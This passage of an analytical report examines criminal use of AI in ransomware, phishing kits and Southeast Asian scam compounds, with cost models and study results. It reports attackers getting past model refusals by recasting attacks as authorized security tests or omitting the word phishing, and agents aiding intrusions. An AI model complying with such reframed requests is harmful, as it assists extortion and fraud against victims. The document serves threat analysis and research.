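Sysdig could not identify the model, so it is unclear whether it was open-weight. The successful steps exploited old flaws, default passwords and settings that the owners had never changed. Sysdig concluded that running ransomware now takes no more skill than running an agent. That is true of causing damage, but the operator failed to make money from the attack.

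### INC, Lynx and The Gentlemen

More experienced criminals kept a person in charge. The security company SOCRadar found an affiliate of INC and Lynx, two closely linked ransomware brands, using a program called CyberStrikeAI to coordinate attacks on FortiGate firewalls through known flaws that the owners had not fixed. Once inside, the affiliate reportedly used the program against the systems that manage a company's accounts and virtual machines. *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools* (BushidoToken, 2026) reports that the affiliate spent $4,500 on models through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. That account does not name the models used, and OpenRouter offers both open-weight and closed ones.

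In October, SOCRadar described a larger operation in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026). *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that investigators found seven exposed servers holding AI conversations, stolen logins and 46 versions of encryption software. The 8,257 messages came from 133 sessions, and the affiliates had targeted an estimated 62 organizations.

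The affiliates used a framework called Phantom, which connected models to tools for every stage from finding victims to extortion. One set of tools handled negotiation and ransom prices, but there is no evidence here that it got anyone to pay. BushidoToken identifies the models as Claude Opus, which is closed, and Kimi, which is open-weight. The affiliates accessed them through OpenRouter and spent $23,900. Using Kimi this way did not give them the main advantages of a downloaded copy, because a company still handled the requests and could close the account.

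The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes an operator who gave AI agents written instructions for each victim and reviewed every step. When a model refused, the operator described the attack as an authorized security test instead of switching to another model. For this group, rewording the request was apparently easier than finding a model without guardrails.

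The agents helped with a lot of work, but reused passwords determined how far many of the attacks got. At one victim, a single password opened the remote-access system, the servers, the backups and the security management software. The attackers recorded mixed results against the security software that large companies use.

### Aurora and the value of a person who opens the door

A Russian-speaking affiliate of the Aurora ransomware group gave an AI agent an even narrower job. *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Cursor, a commercial coding assistant that can run on several companies' models, did hands-on work against ten targets, but only after it had received a login or an existing way in. In total, the affiliate targeted more than 20 organizations in nine countries between April and July 2026 and gained substantial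 access at 17, according to Cyber Security News' *Ransomware Hacker Uses AI to Plan Cyberattacks*.

Four victims appeared on Aurora's public leak site. Ransomware groups mainly use such sites to pressure victims who have not paid, so the number does not show how many attacks earned money. It does suggest that access to 17 networks led to far fewer than 17 ransoms.

### 3AM's attack on schools

In September 2026 an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group broke into a UK school network and used ordinary Windows tools to reach other schools. Investigators did not have the attacker's computer or AI conversations, so they had to infer from the commands that the attacker had used AI.

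The main clue that the attacker may have used an AI model was the timing. In Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools*, the security company Bitdefender reports nine retries, each 40 to 101 seconds after the previous attempt, whether the attacker changed one detail or rewrote the whole command. Moving to a new task took minutes. This pattern would fit a person choosing each task and a model handling the errors. Some commands also contained mistakes typical of a person or model writing from memory instead of checking the manual.

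The agent seems to have been most useful for spreading between schools. The attacker connected the schools' separate account systems so that users from one could log in to another. One wrong setting can make the connection fail, but a model can repeatedly try a setting, read the error and adjust. However, Baciu could not identify the model or rule out that a person was copying its answers by hand. A skilled attacker with prepared scripts might also work at a similar pace, so this case is less certain than those with recovered AI conversations.

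### The Rhysida affiliate

On November 30, 2026, the security company CloudSEK published *Caught in 4K: The Rhysida Files*, about another exposed server, which belonged to an affiliate of the established ransomware group Rhysida. The affiliate used the agent OpenCode. OpenCode's code is public, but the agent can run on open-weight or closed models, and published accounts do not identify which model the affiliate used.

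IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) reports that the agent did reconnaissance and worked on tools, while the affiliate chose the targets and approved sensitive actions. Agents can lose track of long jobs when a session ends, so the affiliate kept files in Russian for each new session that listed what the agent already had access to and what rules it had to follow. One rule was not to test stolen logins without permission.

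Most of what the affiliate tried failed. The affiliate searched hundreds of thousands of British web addresses for one software flaw, with no confirmed break-in, and repeatedly guessed passwords without finding a working login. ThreatRoundup's *A Rhysida Affiliate Left Its Whole Playbook on an Open Server* attributes the confirmed entries to leaked passwords on systems without a second login step, a default password at a forestry company, and an unpatched flaw in Metabase, a data-analysis program.

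Investigators also disagree about who was behind the attacks. Five days before CloudSEK's report, Hunt.io had linked some of the same servers to a Chinese-speaking group using Russian-made tools. CloudSEK argues that the Russian notes and the Rhysida software point to a Russian-speaking affiliate. Such disagreements can easily lead researchers to count one operation as two.

### Why successful gangs may avoid agents

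A week before the Rhysida report, BushidoToken argued that the most successful affiliates had good reasons to avoid AI agents. They already have methods that work, and an unpredictable agent could set off alarms at a large company. They also buy access from brokers, so they have less need for the new hacking agents, most of which are best at finding and entering exposed systems. Commercial AI services may keep records or close accounts. Running a capable model privately requires expensive hardware, which is especially hard to get in Russia because of export controls.

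The argument about risk is convincing because agents' errors have already caused visible damage. At an Australian utility, Claude made a firewall unreachable by changing its settings, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing*.

The 3AM and INC cases weaken the claim that agents offer little help inside a network. BushidoToken also named Rhysida and Qilin among the gangs with no reported use of agents. CloudSEK then found a Rhysida affiliate using AI, and *Ransomware incidents in Japan in the first half of 2026* (Takeda, 2026) reports that Qilin had already "appeared to use AI" in attacks in Japan, though that could mean something much simpler than an agent. Still, *Ransomware : un affidé Rhysida s'est également mis à l'IA* (Marchive, 2026) notes that the list of ransomware brands with AI-using affiliates keeps growing.

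Affiliates can work for several ransomware gangs and choose their own tools, so one affiliate's choice of OpenCode does not show that Rhysida's operators use or pay for it.

The visible cases probably understate the role of open-weight models. A person who runs one at home leaves no records with an AI company, and BushidoToken suspects that top affiliates quietly use such models to write scripts and sort stolen documents. Some direct evidence comes from n0n, a newer gang that used coding agents on models without trained refusals. But n0n also spent more than $7,000 on AI services. Walton told Axios that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open-weight models required more expertise and computing power.

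### Was AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks?

In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* reported a much larger claim. The security company Semperis polled 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries. According to the article, attackers had used AI against 84% of the surveyed victims, and 44% said the attackers had exploited the victims' own AI systems.

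The 84% is therefore a share of surveyed victims, not of attacks that investigators examined. The two shares could differ greatly. If 100 companies each suffered three attacks, and 84 companies believed that AI played a part in one of theirs, 84% of victims would report AI, but in only 84 of the 300 attacks, or 28%.

The word "linked" could also cover anything from a well-written phishing email to an agent that ran most of the attack. Victims often cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote an email, and they rarely see the attacker's computer. Bitdefender's specialists had detailed records of the 3AM attack and still could not identify the model. The survey is better evidence that security staff now expect AI in attacks than of how often criminals use it.

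Counts of published cases have the opposite weakness. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online database, had recorded 289 cyberattacks of all kinds since January 2023 with stated or credibly suspected AI use. It classified AI use as confirmed in 146 and listed a model for 119. People remained in charge in most of them, and AI ran only 25 on its own.

The database had 177 incidents for 2026 by mid-November. KELA counted 3,349 publicly claimed ransomware victims between January 1 and May 13 alone. Published cases cover only a small part of the ransomware trade, even though one case can include many victims. The share of attacks that involve AI is probably well above what the database shows, but neither source is enough to estimate the difference.

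### What cheaper labor does to the smallest worthwhile ransom

The adoption rule asks whether a tool pays for itself. A similar calculation gives the smallest ransom that makes an attack worthwhile. If C is the cost of an attack, p the share of victims who pay and k the share of the ransom that the affiliate keeps, an attack breaks even at a ransom of

R = C / (p × k)

Suppose an attack costs $3,000 in labor and $1,000 in negotiation and laundering, 20% of victims pay, and the affiliate keeps 80% of each ransom. Unit 42's *Hospitality Hacks and Retail Reality Checks* gives 70% to 80% as the usual range for that share. On average, the affiliate receives 16% of the ransom it demands, so it must demand at least $25,000 to cover its $4,000 in costs. If AI cuts labor costs by 90%, the attack costs $1,300 and the smallest worthwhile ransom falls to $8,125.

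Labor became 90% cheaper, but the smallest ransom fell by only about two-thirds because the other costs stayed the same. Even if labor were free, the smallest ransom would still be $6,250.

| Change | Cost of an attack | Smallest worthwhile ransom |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4,000 | $25,000 |
| Labor ten times cheaper | $1,300 | $8,125 |
| The same, plus $385 for the model | $1,685 | About $10,500 |
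| Labor ten times cheaper, but only 10% of victims pay | $1,300 | $16,250 |

The $385 is the $23,900 AI bill in the INC and Gentlemen case divided by the estimated 62 targets. It is rough because some of the bill may have paid for testing or for targets the investigators missed.

The result also depends on when the affiliate pays the other costs. Laundering costs nothing if the victim refuses to pay. If the affiliate paid the whole $1,000 only when a victim paid, the average cost would be $3,200 before AI and $500 after it. The smallest ransom would then fall from $20,000 to $3,125, a proportionally much larger drop.

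Cheaper attacks would make more small businesses worth extorting. They are already common targets, and Takeda found that companies with less than 1 billion yen in capital made up 80% of ransomware victims in Japan in the first half of 2026. Small businesses may also have weaker security software, which would be less likely to catch an agent's noisy mistakes.

However, small ransoms require a lot of negotiation. The BlackCat affiliates' share of one $1.2 million ransom was $960,000. An affiliate who keeps 80% of each $8,125 ransom would need 148 payments to earn that much before costs. If 20% of victims paid, this would take about 740 attacks. A person or a model would have to handle all those conversations, and the money would still need laundering.

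### A 70-cent laboratory attack

These costs help explain why a laboratory prototype was much cheaper to run. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), by Raz and colleagues at New York University, describes a system in which a language model examined a computer, chose valuable files, wrote code to steal or encrypt them and composed a ransom note. A complete run cost about $0.70 at the prices of a leading commercial model. The researchers also showed that open-weight models could do the work, so an attacker with suitable hardware would not have to pay an AI company.

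The $0.70 covers only the model's computing, not finding and entering a victim's network, failed attempts, negotiation or laundering. In the break-even example, replacing the $385 with $0.70 lowers the smallest ransom from about $10,500 to just over $8,100. That saving of about 23% is useful, but much smaller than the drop of more than 99% in the AI bill.

The INC and Gentlemen affiliates spent roughly 550 times as much per target as the prototype cost per run. They attacked whole company networks over many sessions, while the prototype started on a computer it could already use. Laboratory costs are therefore a better guide to how cheap one stage of an attack could become than to what an attack costs today.

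### Getting more from each victim

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), Carlini and colleagues argued that models could tailor an attack to each victim, which could raise profits beyond what lower costs alone would allow. Ordinary ransomware treats every computer much the same, because reading everyone's files would take too much labor. A model could search a victim's files for the most damaging secret and base the demand on it.

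The researchers tested the idea on emails from Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001. Without human help, a model found evidence that an executive was having an affair with another employee, which a criminal could use for blackmail. The test did not show whether anyone would pay to keep such information private. Some of the proposed attacks were still too expensive for wide use in 2025.

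Tailoring could raise the share of victims who pay (p) or the amount they will pay. If it raised p from 20% to 25%, the smallest worthwhile ransom would fall from $25,000 to $20,000, even if labor costs stayed the same. Tailoring would also help criminals extort victims who can restore their systems from backups, because criminals can still threaten to publish stolen secrets.

### More attacks, but not more money

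Criminals have a reason to look for such methods because only 28% of victims paid in 2025. At that rate, the smallest worthwhile ransom in the original example would be about $17,900. If the rate fell to 10%, the minimum would rise to $50,000, so more victims refusing to pay can cancel out a large saving in labor.

Ransom income fell that year even though gangs claimed more attacks. This fits RUSI's argument that ransomware grew because the business changed, not because the technology improved. By this reasoning, an AI agent that breaks into more companies will not make a gang much richer if the victims don't pay.

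The rise of The Gentlemen partly supports this. *Infostealers, AI, and a 90% Affiliate Cut Fuel The Gentlemen group’s Rise* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the group listed 483 victims in 66 countries by June 13, 2026, less than a year after it appeared. The group used AI, but it also relied heavily on stolen logins and let affiliates keep 90% of each ransom. On a $1.2 million ransom, an affiliate would earn $120,000 more than with an 80% share, which is five times what the INC and Gentlemen affiliates spent on AI for their whole campaign. The affiliates' larger share is therefore a simpler explanation for the group's growth than its AI tools, although the two effects are hard to separate.

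Despite The Gentlemen's generous terms, an affiliate known as Azazel cheated the group. Azazel used the group's tools and negotiation channels against more than two dozen organizations, then published their data on a separate leak site and kept the proceeds, according to IntelFusions' *Ransomware affiliate robbed victims and his own gang too* (2026). CloudSEK found that Azazel also used an AI assistant.

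This case also suggests how AI could eventually weaken RUSI's distinction between business and technology. Affiliates give operators a share of the ransom because they need software, a leak site and support. If agents can supply more of these, skilled affiliates could leave the gangs and keep the whole ransom, so a technical change would lead to a business one. They would still need to convince victims that paying will get their data back, which is harder for an unknown criminal with no record of keeping that promise.

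## Phishing kits

In 2008 a phishing kit was a set of files that a criminal had to install on a web server. Many kits were free, but some of their authors took stolen data instead of money.

That year Cova, Kruegel and Vigna, in *There is No Free Phish*, examined 503 working kits. They downloaded 353 from websites that gave kits away and found 150 on live phishing sites, where careless phishers had left the original files. They ran each kit on an isolated system, entered made-up details in its forms and recorded every email address to which it sent them. If an address did not appear openly in the kit's code, they concluded that someone had hidden it there. They found hidden addresses in 129 of the free kits, slightly more than a third, and in 61 of those from live sites, about 40%.

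A beginner could set up such a kit by adding an email address to one line of code, but probably wouldn't notice a second, disguised address that also sent the stolen logins to the kit's author. Cova and colleagues argued that kit authors were leaving the risky and laborious work to their users. If 100 beginners each stole 20 logins, the author would receive 2,000 without contacting any victims. The beginners would then be competing with the author to empty the same accounts.

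### From a package to a subscription

A developer who sells subscriptions to a kit earns money from customers openly and keeps running the kit for them. *Out of the shadows*, a 2024 report by the security company Netcraft, describes Darcula, a Chinese-language service that charged by the month and could add new features to its fake websites while they were online. To get new features, users of older kits had to remove and reinstall the files.

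The phishing kit Tycoon 2FA cost a few hundred dollars a month, according to Okta's *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks* (2026). Its first version could not get past a second login step. As more companies required one, the developer added a way to pass the victim's password and code to the real website and keep the session token, the data a site uses to recognize someone who has already logged in. A criminal with the token needs neither the password nor the code, and can sometimes keep access even after the victim changes the password, as Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026) explains. The kit had one primary developer, whose partners handled marketing, payments and support. Microsoft's *Defending the gates* (2026) links the service to an estimated 96,000 victims.

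RaccoonO365, which imitated Microsoft's login pages, gives a better idea of what customers got for their money. Microsoft traced at least $100,000 in payments and estimated that they covered 100 to 200 subscriptions, or $500 to $1,000 each. Customers stole at least 5,000 logins from July 2024 until Microsoft seized 338 of the service's websites in September 2025. That is 25 to 50 logins per subscription, at about $20 each, though this price is rough because both totals are minimums. The service's Telegram channel had more than 850 members, several times the estimated number of subscriptions.

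The largest claims concern Lighthouse, a Chinese kit for stealing card details through text messages. Google sued 25 unnamed people over it in November 2025, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported. Google's *A dual strategy* says Lighthouse harmed more than a million people in over 120 countries and offered at least 107 page designs with Google's branding. The complaint also cites 32,094 websites that imitated the US Postal Service between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Michigan Public (2025). TechRadar's *Google sues Chinese hacker group which allegedly stole $1 billion* gives a much higher figure of up to 115 million compromised US cards. That would be about 100 cards for each victim Google counted, so the figure is better treated as an upper limit. The business relies on copying brands and sending texts in bulk, neither of which requires a language model.

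### What AI added to the kits

Darcula could already imitate almost any company before it had generative AI. An earlier version came with designs for more than 200 brands, according to SC Media's *Revamped darcula phishing kit impersonates sites with just a link*. In early 2025 the developers added a tool that copied whatever website the customer chose. Netcraft's *The Bleeding Edge of Phishing* reported that the tool used ordinary browser automation.

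The AI feature followed on April 23, 2025. It wrote forms for collecting victims' details, added fields on request and translated them, according to Netcraft's *AI-Enabled Darcula-Suite Makes Phishing Kits More Accessible, Easier to Deploy*. This probably helped most with small brands and less common languages, which had no ready-made pages. Netcraft, which sells services for removing fake websites, expected the new version to become more popular than the old one, but did not report how many customers used the AI.

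To conceal their phishing, Tycoon 2FA's operators used AI to generate harmless-looking pages for visitors who failed a location check, according to CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown*.

| Service | What it already did | What AI added | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darcula | Copied websites and supplied scam forms | New forms and translation | Unknown |
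| RaccoonO365 | Imitated Microsoft and got past second login steps | "AI-MailCheck," which the sellers said would make attacks larger and more effective | Unknown |
| Tycoon 2FA | Imitated login pages and captured session tokens | Decoy pages | Unknown |

Nobody has publicly identified the models, so these cases don't show whether the developers needed open weights. They could probably have used either kind of model, since small open-weight models can translate a form and a closed model would be unlikely to refuse a request for an address form.

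Ordinary software can also personalize messages to some extent. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) describes a campaign that reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organizations in under three hours on June 1, 2026. It used a script that inserted executives' names into two standard messages and tracked who opened them. A language model could do more by researching each recipient and writing them a different message.

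### Do people fall for AI-written messages?

The best-known experiments on this question used models that are now far out of date. In the earlier one, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023), people clicked on 30% to 44% of emails written by GPT, 69% to 79% of emails that humans wrote using an established persuasion method, and 19% to 28% of generic phishing emails.

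A year later the gap seemed to have closed. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people around universities on the pretext of sending them targeted marketing emails, and randomly divided them into four groups. One group received a generic phishing email and another received one written by human experts. For the third, GPT-4o searched for public information about each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used it to write a personal message. The fourth group received similar AI emails that a human could correct. Most models refused explicit requests for phishing emails, but complied when the request did not mention phishing.

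The AI emails did as well as the experts' email, but each group had only about 25 people, so the true difference could have been more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The test also did not compare human and AI writers doing the same job, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), a journal version of the study, reports the same click rates from the same number of participants, so it does not add a second test.

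*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger experiment and gave the human writer a fairer chance. The researchers sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. For 3,310 of them, open-weight models running on the researchers' own hardware collected details about the recipients and wrote the emails. For another 100, a senior researcher spent seven minutes per person reading the same kind of information and writing an email.

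| | Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | Czybik and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic email | 12% clicked | About 4% |
| Personal email by AI | 54% | 10% |
| Targeted email by a human | 54% | 24% |
| AI email with human corrections | 56% | Not tested |
| Models for the personal emails | Closed | Open-weight |

The human beat the AI by a wide margin, so the parity found in 2024 did not hold in this test. However, the open-weight models were fairly small, and ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets in a brief trial. The university had also warned staff to expect a phishing exercise, which probably lowered all the click rates.

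Czybik and colleagues concluded that personalization nearly tripled the click rate, but this probably overstates its effect. Most people who received generic emails had no public information online, and they may have differed in other ways, such as using their accounts less. Among smaller groups who did have public information, generic emails had click rates of 3.3% to 7.6%, averaging about 6%. The rate for personalized AI emails was less than twice that average. Employees with the longest profiles clicked half as often as the others, perhaps because the models wrote vaguer messages when given more detail.

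People also tend to rate AI-written emails favorably. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated them 4.17 for realism on average, compared with 3.77 for the study's other phishing emails. But people may behave differently when an email arrives in their inbox than when they calmly rate it in a study.

### How profitable would this be?

Heiding and colleagues estimated the expected income from one phishing email as

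p × q × m

where p is the chance of a click, q is the chance that a click leads to a payment and m is the amount. They set m at $136 from industry estimates. Lacking data on q, they borrowed it from legitimate marketing, where a typical figure is 2.35%. With a 54% click rate, an AI email would bring in about $1.73.

Each email cost five cents and took a minute of labor. At Russian wages, the AI method earned about $95 an hour after the cost of the criminal's time, while the human experts' method lost $2. With a much more favorable q of 7.9%, the profits were $339 and $6, a ratio similar to the paper's headline estimate that AI could raise profits up to 50 times. These figures are probably too high because they leave out the work of turning a click into money.

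Building the system also took about 260 hours, which the researchers valued at $16,120. At the typical q, a criminal would have to email 10,213 people to recover that cost. This number depends heavily on the click rate. If only 10% of people click, as in the German test, each email brings in 32 cents and leaves a profit of about 18 cents, so the criminal would need about 90,000 targets.

### One developer can reach every customer

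Few individual fraudsters could research and email 90,000 people, but a kit with 200 subscribers would reach that total if each subscriber targeted 450. That is far fewer than the 9,000 addresses a day that RaccoonO365 let each customer enter. The developer could recover the $16,120 by charging each subscriber an extra $81.

Once one programmer connects a model to a phishing kit, every subscriber can use it the same day without knowing anything about AI. A survey that counted only criminals with AI skills might therefore find one person where hundreds use the technology, which would make risk estimates based on the number of users too low. Counting every subscriber could make those estimates too high, because some will ignore the new feature.

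The same arrangement gives police and courts a single target, and seizing it can cut off every subscriber from the AI feature and the rest of the kit.

### What happened after the Tycoon 2FA takedown

In March 2026, Microsoft, Europol and their partners seized 330 web domains that Tycoon 2FA used. Three security vendors measured what followed, and their results seem to conflict.

| Source | What it counted | Before | After |
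|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Emails linked to the kit | 15.1 million a month in the second half of 2025 | 1.2 million in June 2026 |
| CrowdStrike | Attacks on its customers | Early 2026 levels | Down to 25% for two days, then back to earlier levels |
| Okta | Phishing attempts it detected | 885 in the month before | 1,470 through the end of March, then 631 in April |

Timing explains much of the disagreement. CrowdStrike described only the first weeks, when Okta also saw more activity. Microsoft's steepest drop, 74%, came in May. Tycoon 2FA apparently reopened quickly but lost most of its business over the next few months. It had to leave Cloudflare, whose services had made its pages harder to detect, and moved many of its new sites to Russian domains. CrowdStrike knew of no action against the people behind the service.

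Microsoft reports a 92% decline, but some of it came before the takedown. Microsoft recorded a 54% drop in January and a partial recovery in February. Its monthly percentages imply about 8.7 million emails in February, the last full month before the seizure, so the decline from February to June was about 86%. The decline still lasted much longer than the effect of the booter takedowns.

Microsoft thinks Tycoon 2FA gained customers when earlier actions disrupted two competitors, Caffeine and RaccoonO365. But the RaccoonO365 seizure cannot explain Tycoon's peak, because Okta's detections were highest in July 2025, two months before the seizure.

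By June 2026 no single kit had replaced Tycoon 2FA on a similar scale. Okta found signs that some Tycoon 2FA users had moved to kits such as EvilTokens, which trick victims into approving a login on the criminal's device. Malicious calls through Microsoft Teams rose to nearly ten times their mid-2025 level, though nobody has shown that former Tycoon 2FA customers made them.

Phishing as a whole fell much less. Microsoft detected 2.7 billion phishing emails in April and 2.4 billion in June. Even at 15.1 million emails a month, Tycoon 2FA would have accounted for less than 1% of either total. So Microsoft's earlier claim that the kit was behind 62% of blocked phishing presumably refers to a much narrower category.

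## Scam compounds

Romance and investment scams have to hold a victim's attention for weeks, compared with only a few minutes for a phishing page, so the gangs behind scam compounds depend on large numbers of people who can chat.

### Who does the work

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 included managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans that survivors drew and staff numbers that human resources workers confirmed. About 87% of the staff found victims and won their trust, mostly by text message. The other 13% managed the workers, took the victims' money, laundered it or ran the technology.

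The workers start by contacting many strangers, often by pretending to have texted a wrong number. In the first few conversations they ask about the person's age, job, family and investing experience, and the team decides whether to continue. They then chat with the chosen victims for weeks or months, following scripts and pretending to be someone attractive and successful. Once a victim trusts them, the workers must hand the conversation to senior staff, who persuade the victim to deposit money on a fake investment site. The site shows fake gains, and victims can often withdraw a little money at first. One trafficking victim had heard that a copy of such a site cost just over $200.

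Traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man, to a compound in Myanmar, where he pretended to be "Ella," a 28-year-old Singaporean, and had four days to make each victim fall in love with her. According to the Associated Press' *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026), he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift while supervisors with electric batons walked among the desks. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people in a month. That is more than 1,600 a day, so most of them probably received little more than an opening message.

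*The business of exploitation* (Amerhauser and Thill, 2025), based on research from the first half of 2024, reports wages of $300 to $700 a month for compound workers, which some people in Southeast Asia find attractive. But many compounds withhold wages or charge workers inflated prices for food and housing. One person worked 70 hours a week and spent an entire $600 salary repaying debts to the employer. Workers who miss their quotas can lose pay or be tortured, and some compounds in Myanmar demand $1,500 to $22,000 from anyone who wants to leave. *Inside the economics of Southeast Asia's scam centers* (Hansen, 2026) calls this system "paid but forced labor."

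Compounds also make money from the workers themselves. They sell workers to one another for $1,000 to $15,000 in Cambodia and up to $10,000 in Myanmar. Families have paid ransoms of $3,000 to $100,000, and some still did not get their relatives back.

Bribes are a further cost. A Vietnamese trafficking victim told investigators that a compound manager in O'Smach, Cambodia, paid the local police $30,000 a month.

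### Guarantee marketplaces

Compounds buy many of their supplies on guarantee marketplaces, which operate through channels on the messaging app Telegram. The marketplace holds the buyer's payment in escrow until the seller meets the agreed conditions. This reduces the cheating that was common in the card-trading chat rooms of the 2000s, but both sides have to trust the marketplace with the money.

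Amerhauser and Thill found that these marketplaces sold fake investment platforms, equipment for using many phone numbers at once, registered Starlink satellite internet accounts, money laundering services and torture devices. One of the largest, Huione Guarantee, reportedly processed $49 billion from 2021 onward, most of it apparently illicit. Huione denies this and describes itself as a neutral guarantor.

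A UN estimate from April 2025 is about half as large. According to FullyCrypto's *Crypto Crime Rings Have Globalized, UN Warns*, the UN estimated that illicit marketplaces in Southeast Asia handled over $24 billion in cryptocurrency between 2021 and 2024. Both figures include money passing through the marketplaces to launderers, so neither shows how much compounds spend on supplies.

### Software for running a compound

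In February 2026 C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates security threats, published *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), an investigation of AI software that it carried out with the Associated Press. The investigators interviewed scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines about their tools. They then downloaded some of the tools, examined the code for references to AI models, and traced who had registered the sellers' websites. They also read a 2024 job advertisement for a programmer to build one of the tools.

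The investigation covered two sellers. 007TG offered 13 products, including tools for bulk messaging, temporary phone numbers and virtual payment cards. KT sold translation software. Both advertised on Telegram to Chinese businesses that wanted to expand abroad.

| Product | What it does | AI found in it | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRM Champion, from 007TG | Combines chats from 15 platforms, drafts replies and passes targets from one worker to another | OpenAI's models, and possibly others | Which models, because the code is encrypted |
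| CloudSeven, from 007TG | Takes screenshots of workers' screens and reports on their behavior | More than 20 models and providers, including OpenAI, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen | Which models, if any, do the monitoring |
| KT Smart Translation | Translates chats in over 100 languages and suggests replies | ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Gemini, along with the translation services Google Translate, DeepL and Papago | Who owns it |

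KT's role-play chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, could help a worker with little education pose as an expert. The worker entered information about a profession, and the chatbot stored it and suggested suitable replies. KT could also translate the conversations into Chinese, so Chinese-speaking supervisors could check on workers writing in languages the supervisors did not know.

Di Girolamo concluded that 007TG was probably the same business as HiSeven, a marketing company in Singapore. Their websites had nearly identical text and shared registration details. HiSeven signed an agreement with Alibaba Cloud in 2024, and Alibaba's online marketplace listed both 007TG tools in the table. KT claimed to belong to a Singaporean company that does not appear in the country's business register.

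Reporters found no evidence that the American technology companies had broken the law, and the software also has legitimate uses, according to the Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*. An exporter, for example, might also want to translate messages and manage customers on several platforms. The code alone could not show that scammers used these products, so the interviews are important evidence.

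TRM Labs, a company that sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, found that scammers who bought the two sellers' tools took in tens of millions of dollars. This does not show how much the AI contributed, because gangs that were already successful could more easily afford the software. The amount is at most about 0.1% of the estimated scam losses in the region in 2025, though TRM Labs counted only the buyers it could trace.

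007TG closed in December 2025 and blamed hackers. At about the same time, trading effectively stopped in the public Telegram groups of Tudou Guarantee, another marketplace popular with scammers. Di Girolamo could not establish whether the two events had a common cause.

### What the UN and OpenAI found

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) documented similar tools in *Emerging threats* (2025). The gangs' tools included multilingual chatbots, cloned voices and software that contacted victims automatically, according to TechRepublic's *Southeast Asia Scam Compounds Turn AI Into a Cybersecurity Threat* (2026). In July 2026, UNODC reported that gangs were using AI translation to target speakers of many languages at once. It also expected them to adopt AI agents that could find victims, deceive them and launder cryptocurrency with less human help, McPherson reported for Reuters.

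Ten days later, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) described a group probably based in or near Poipet, a Cambodian border city. Its members used ChatGPT to invent personas, translate messages to victims and create images of forged passports and legal notices. They also used it to recruit and manage workers, by advertising "chatter" jobs with free flights and meals and by keeping records of workers' debts, salary deductions and fines.

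### Why scammers preferred implausible emails

In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012), Cormac Herley asked why fraudsters told a story that many people already recognized as a scam. Sending an email costs almost nothing, but someone has to spend time on each reply. An absurd email puts off most of the people who would answer a plausible one but become suspicious before paying, so those who reply are mainly the most gullible.

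The scammer's profit is

y × G − n × w

where n is the number of people who reply, y is the number who eventually pay, G is the average payment and w is the cost of a conversation. Suppose a scammer sends one of two emails to a million people, and each person who pays loses $2,000.

| | Absurd email | Plausible email |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 1,200 | 50,600 |
| People who pay | 200 | 600 |
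| Income | $400,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Profit if a conversation costs $20 | $376,000 | $188,000 |
| Profit if a conversation costs $1 | $398,800 | $1,149,400 |

When each conversation costs the scammer $20, the absurd email is twice as profitable as the plausible one, but below about $16 the plausible email earns more. If AI cuts the cost to $1, the scammer has good reason to switch to the plausible email, and three times as many people would lose money, even if the model is no more persuasive than a person.

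Workers in scam compounds use early conversations to filter out people who have little money, rarely reply or keep expressing doubts, because building trust takes so much time. If conversations cost less, a compound could continue with more of them. But senior staff would still have to handle the final stage, so unpromising victims would still waste some expensive labor. Contacting more people also gives messaging platforms more chances to notice the compound's accounts and close them.

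### An experiment with AI and human operators

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could build trust as well as a person. They recruited volunteers for a study of how people form relationships online and told them they would chat with two partners for a week. One partner was a person and the other an AI agent, but the volunteers did not know this. The volunteers texted with both on WhatsApp and were asked to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each.

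The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o mainly for summaries and memory. Other software delayed its replies, split long messages into short ones and added typos. If a volunteer went quiet, the agent sometimes restarted the conversation. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

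Of the 22 people who finished, 46% (about ten) installed the app that the AI recommended and 18% (about four) installed the one that the human recommended. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more, and one called it "a very good listener." They sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

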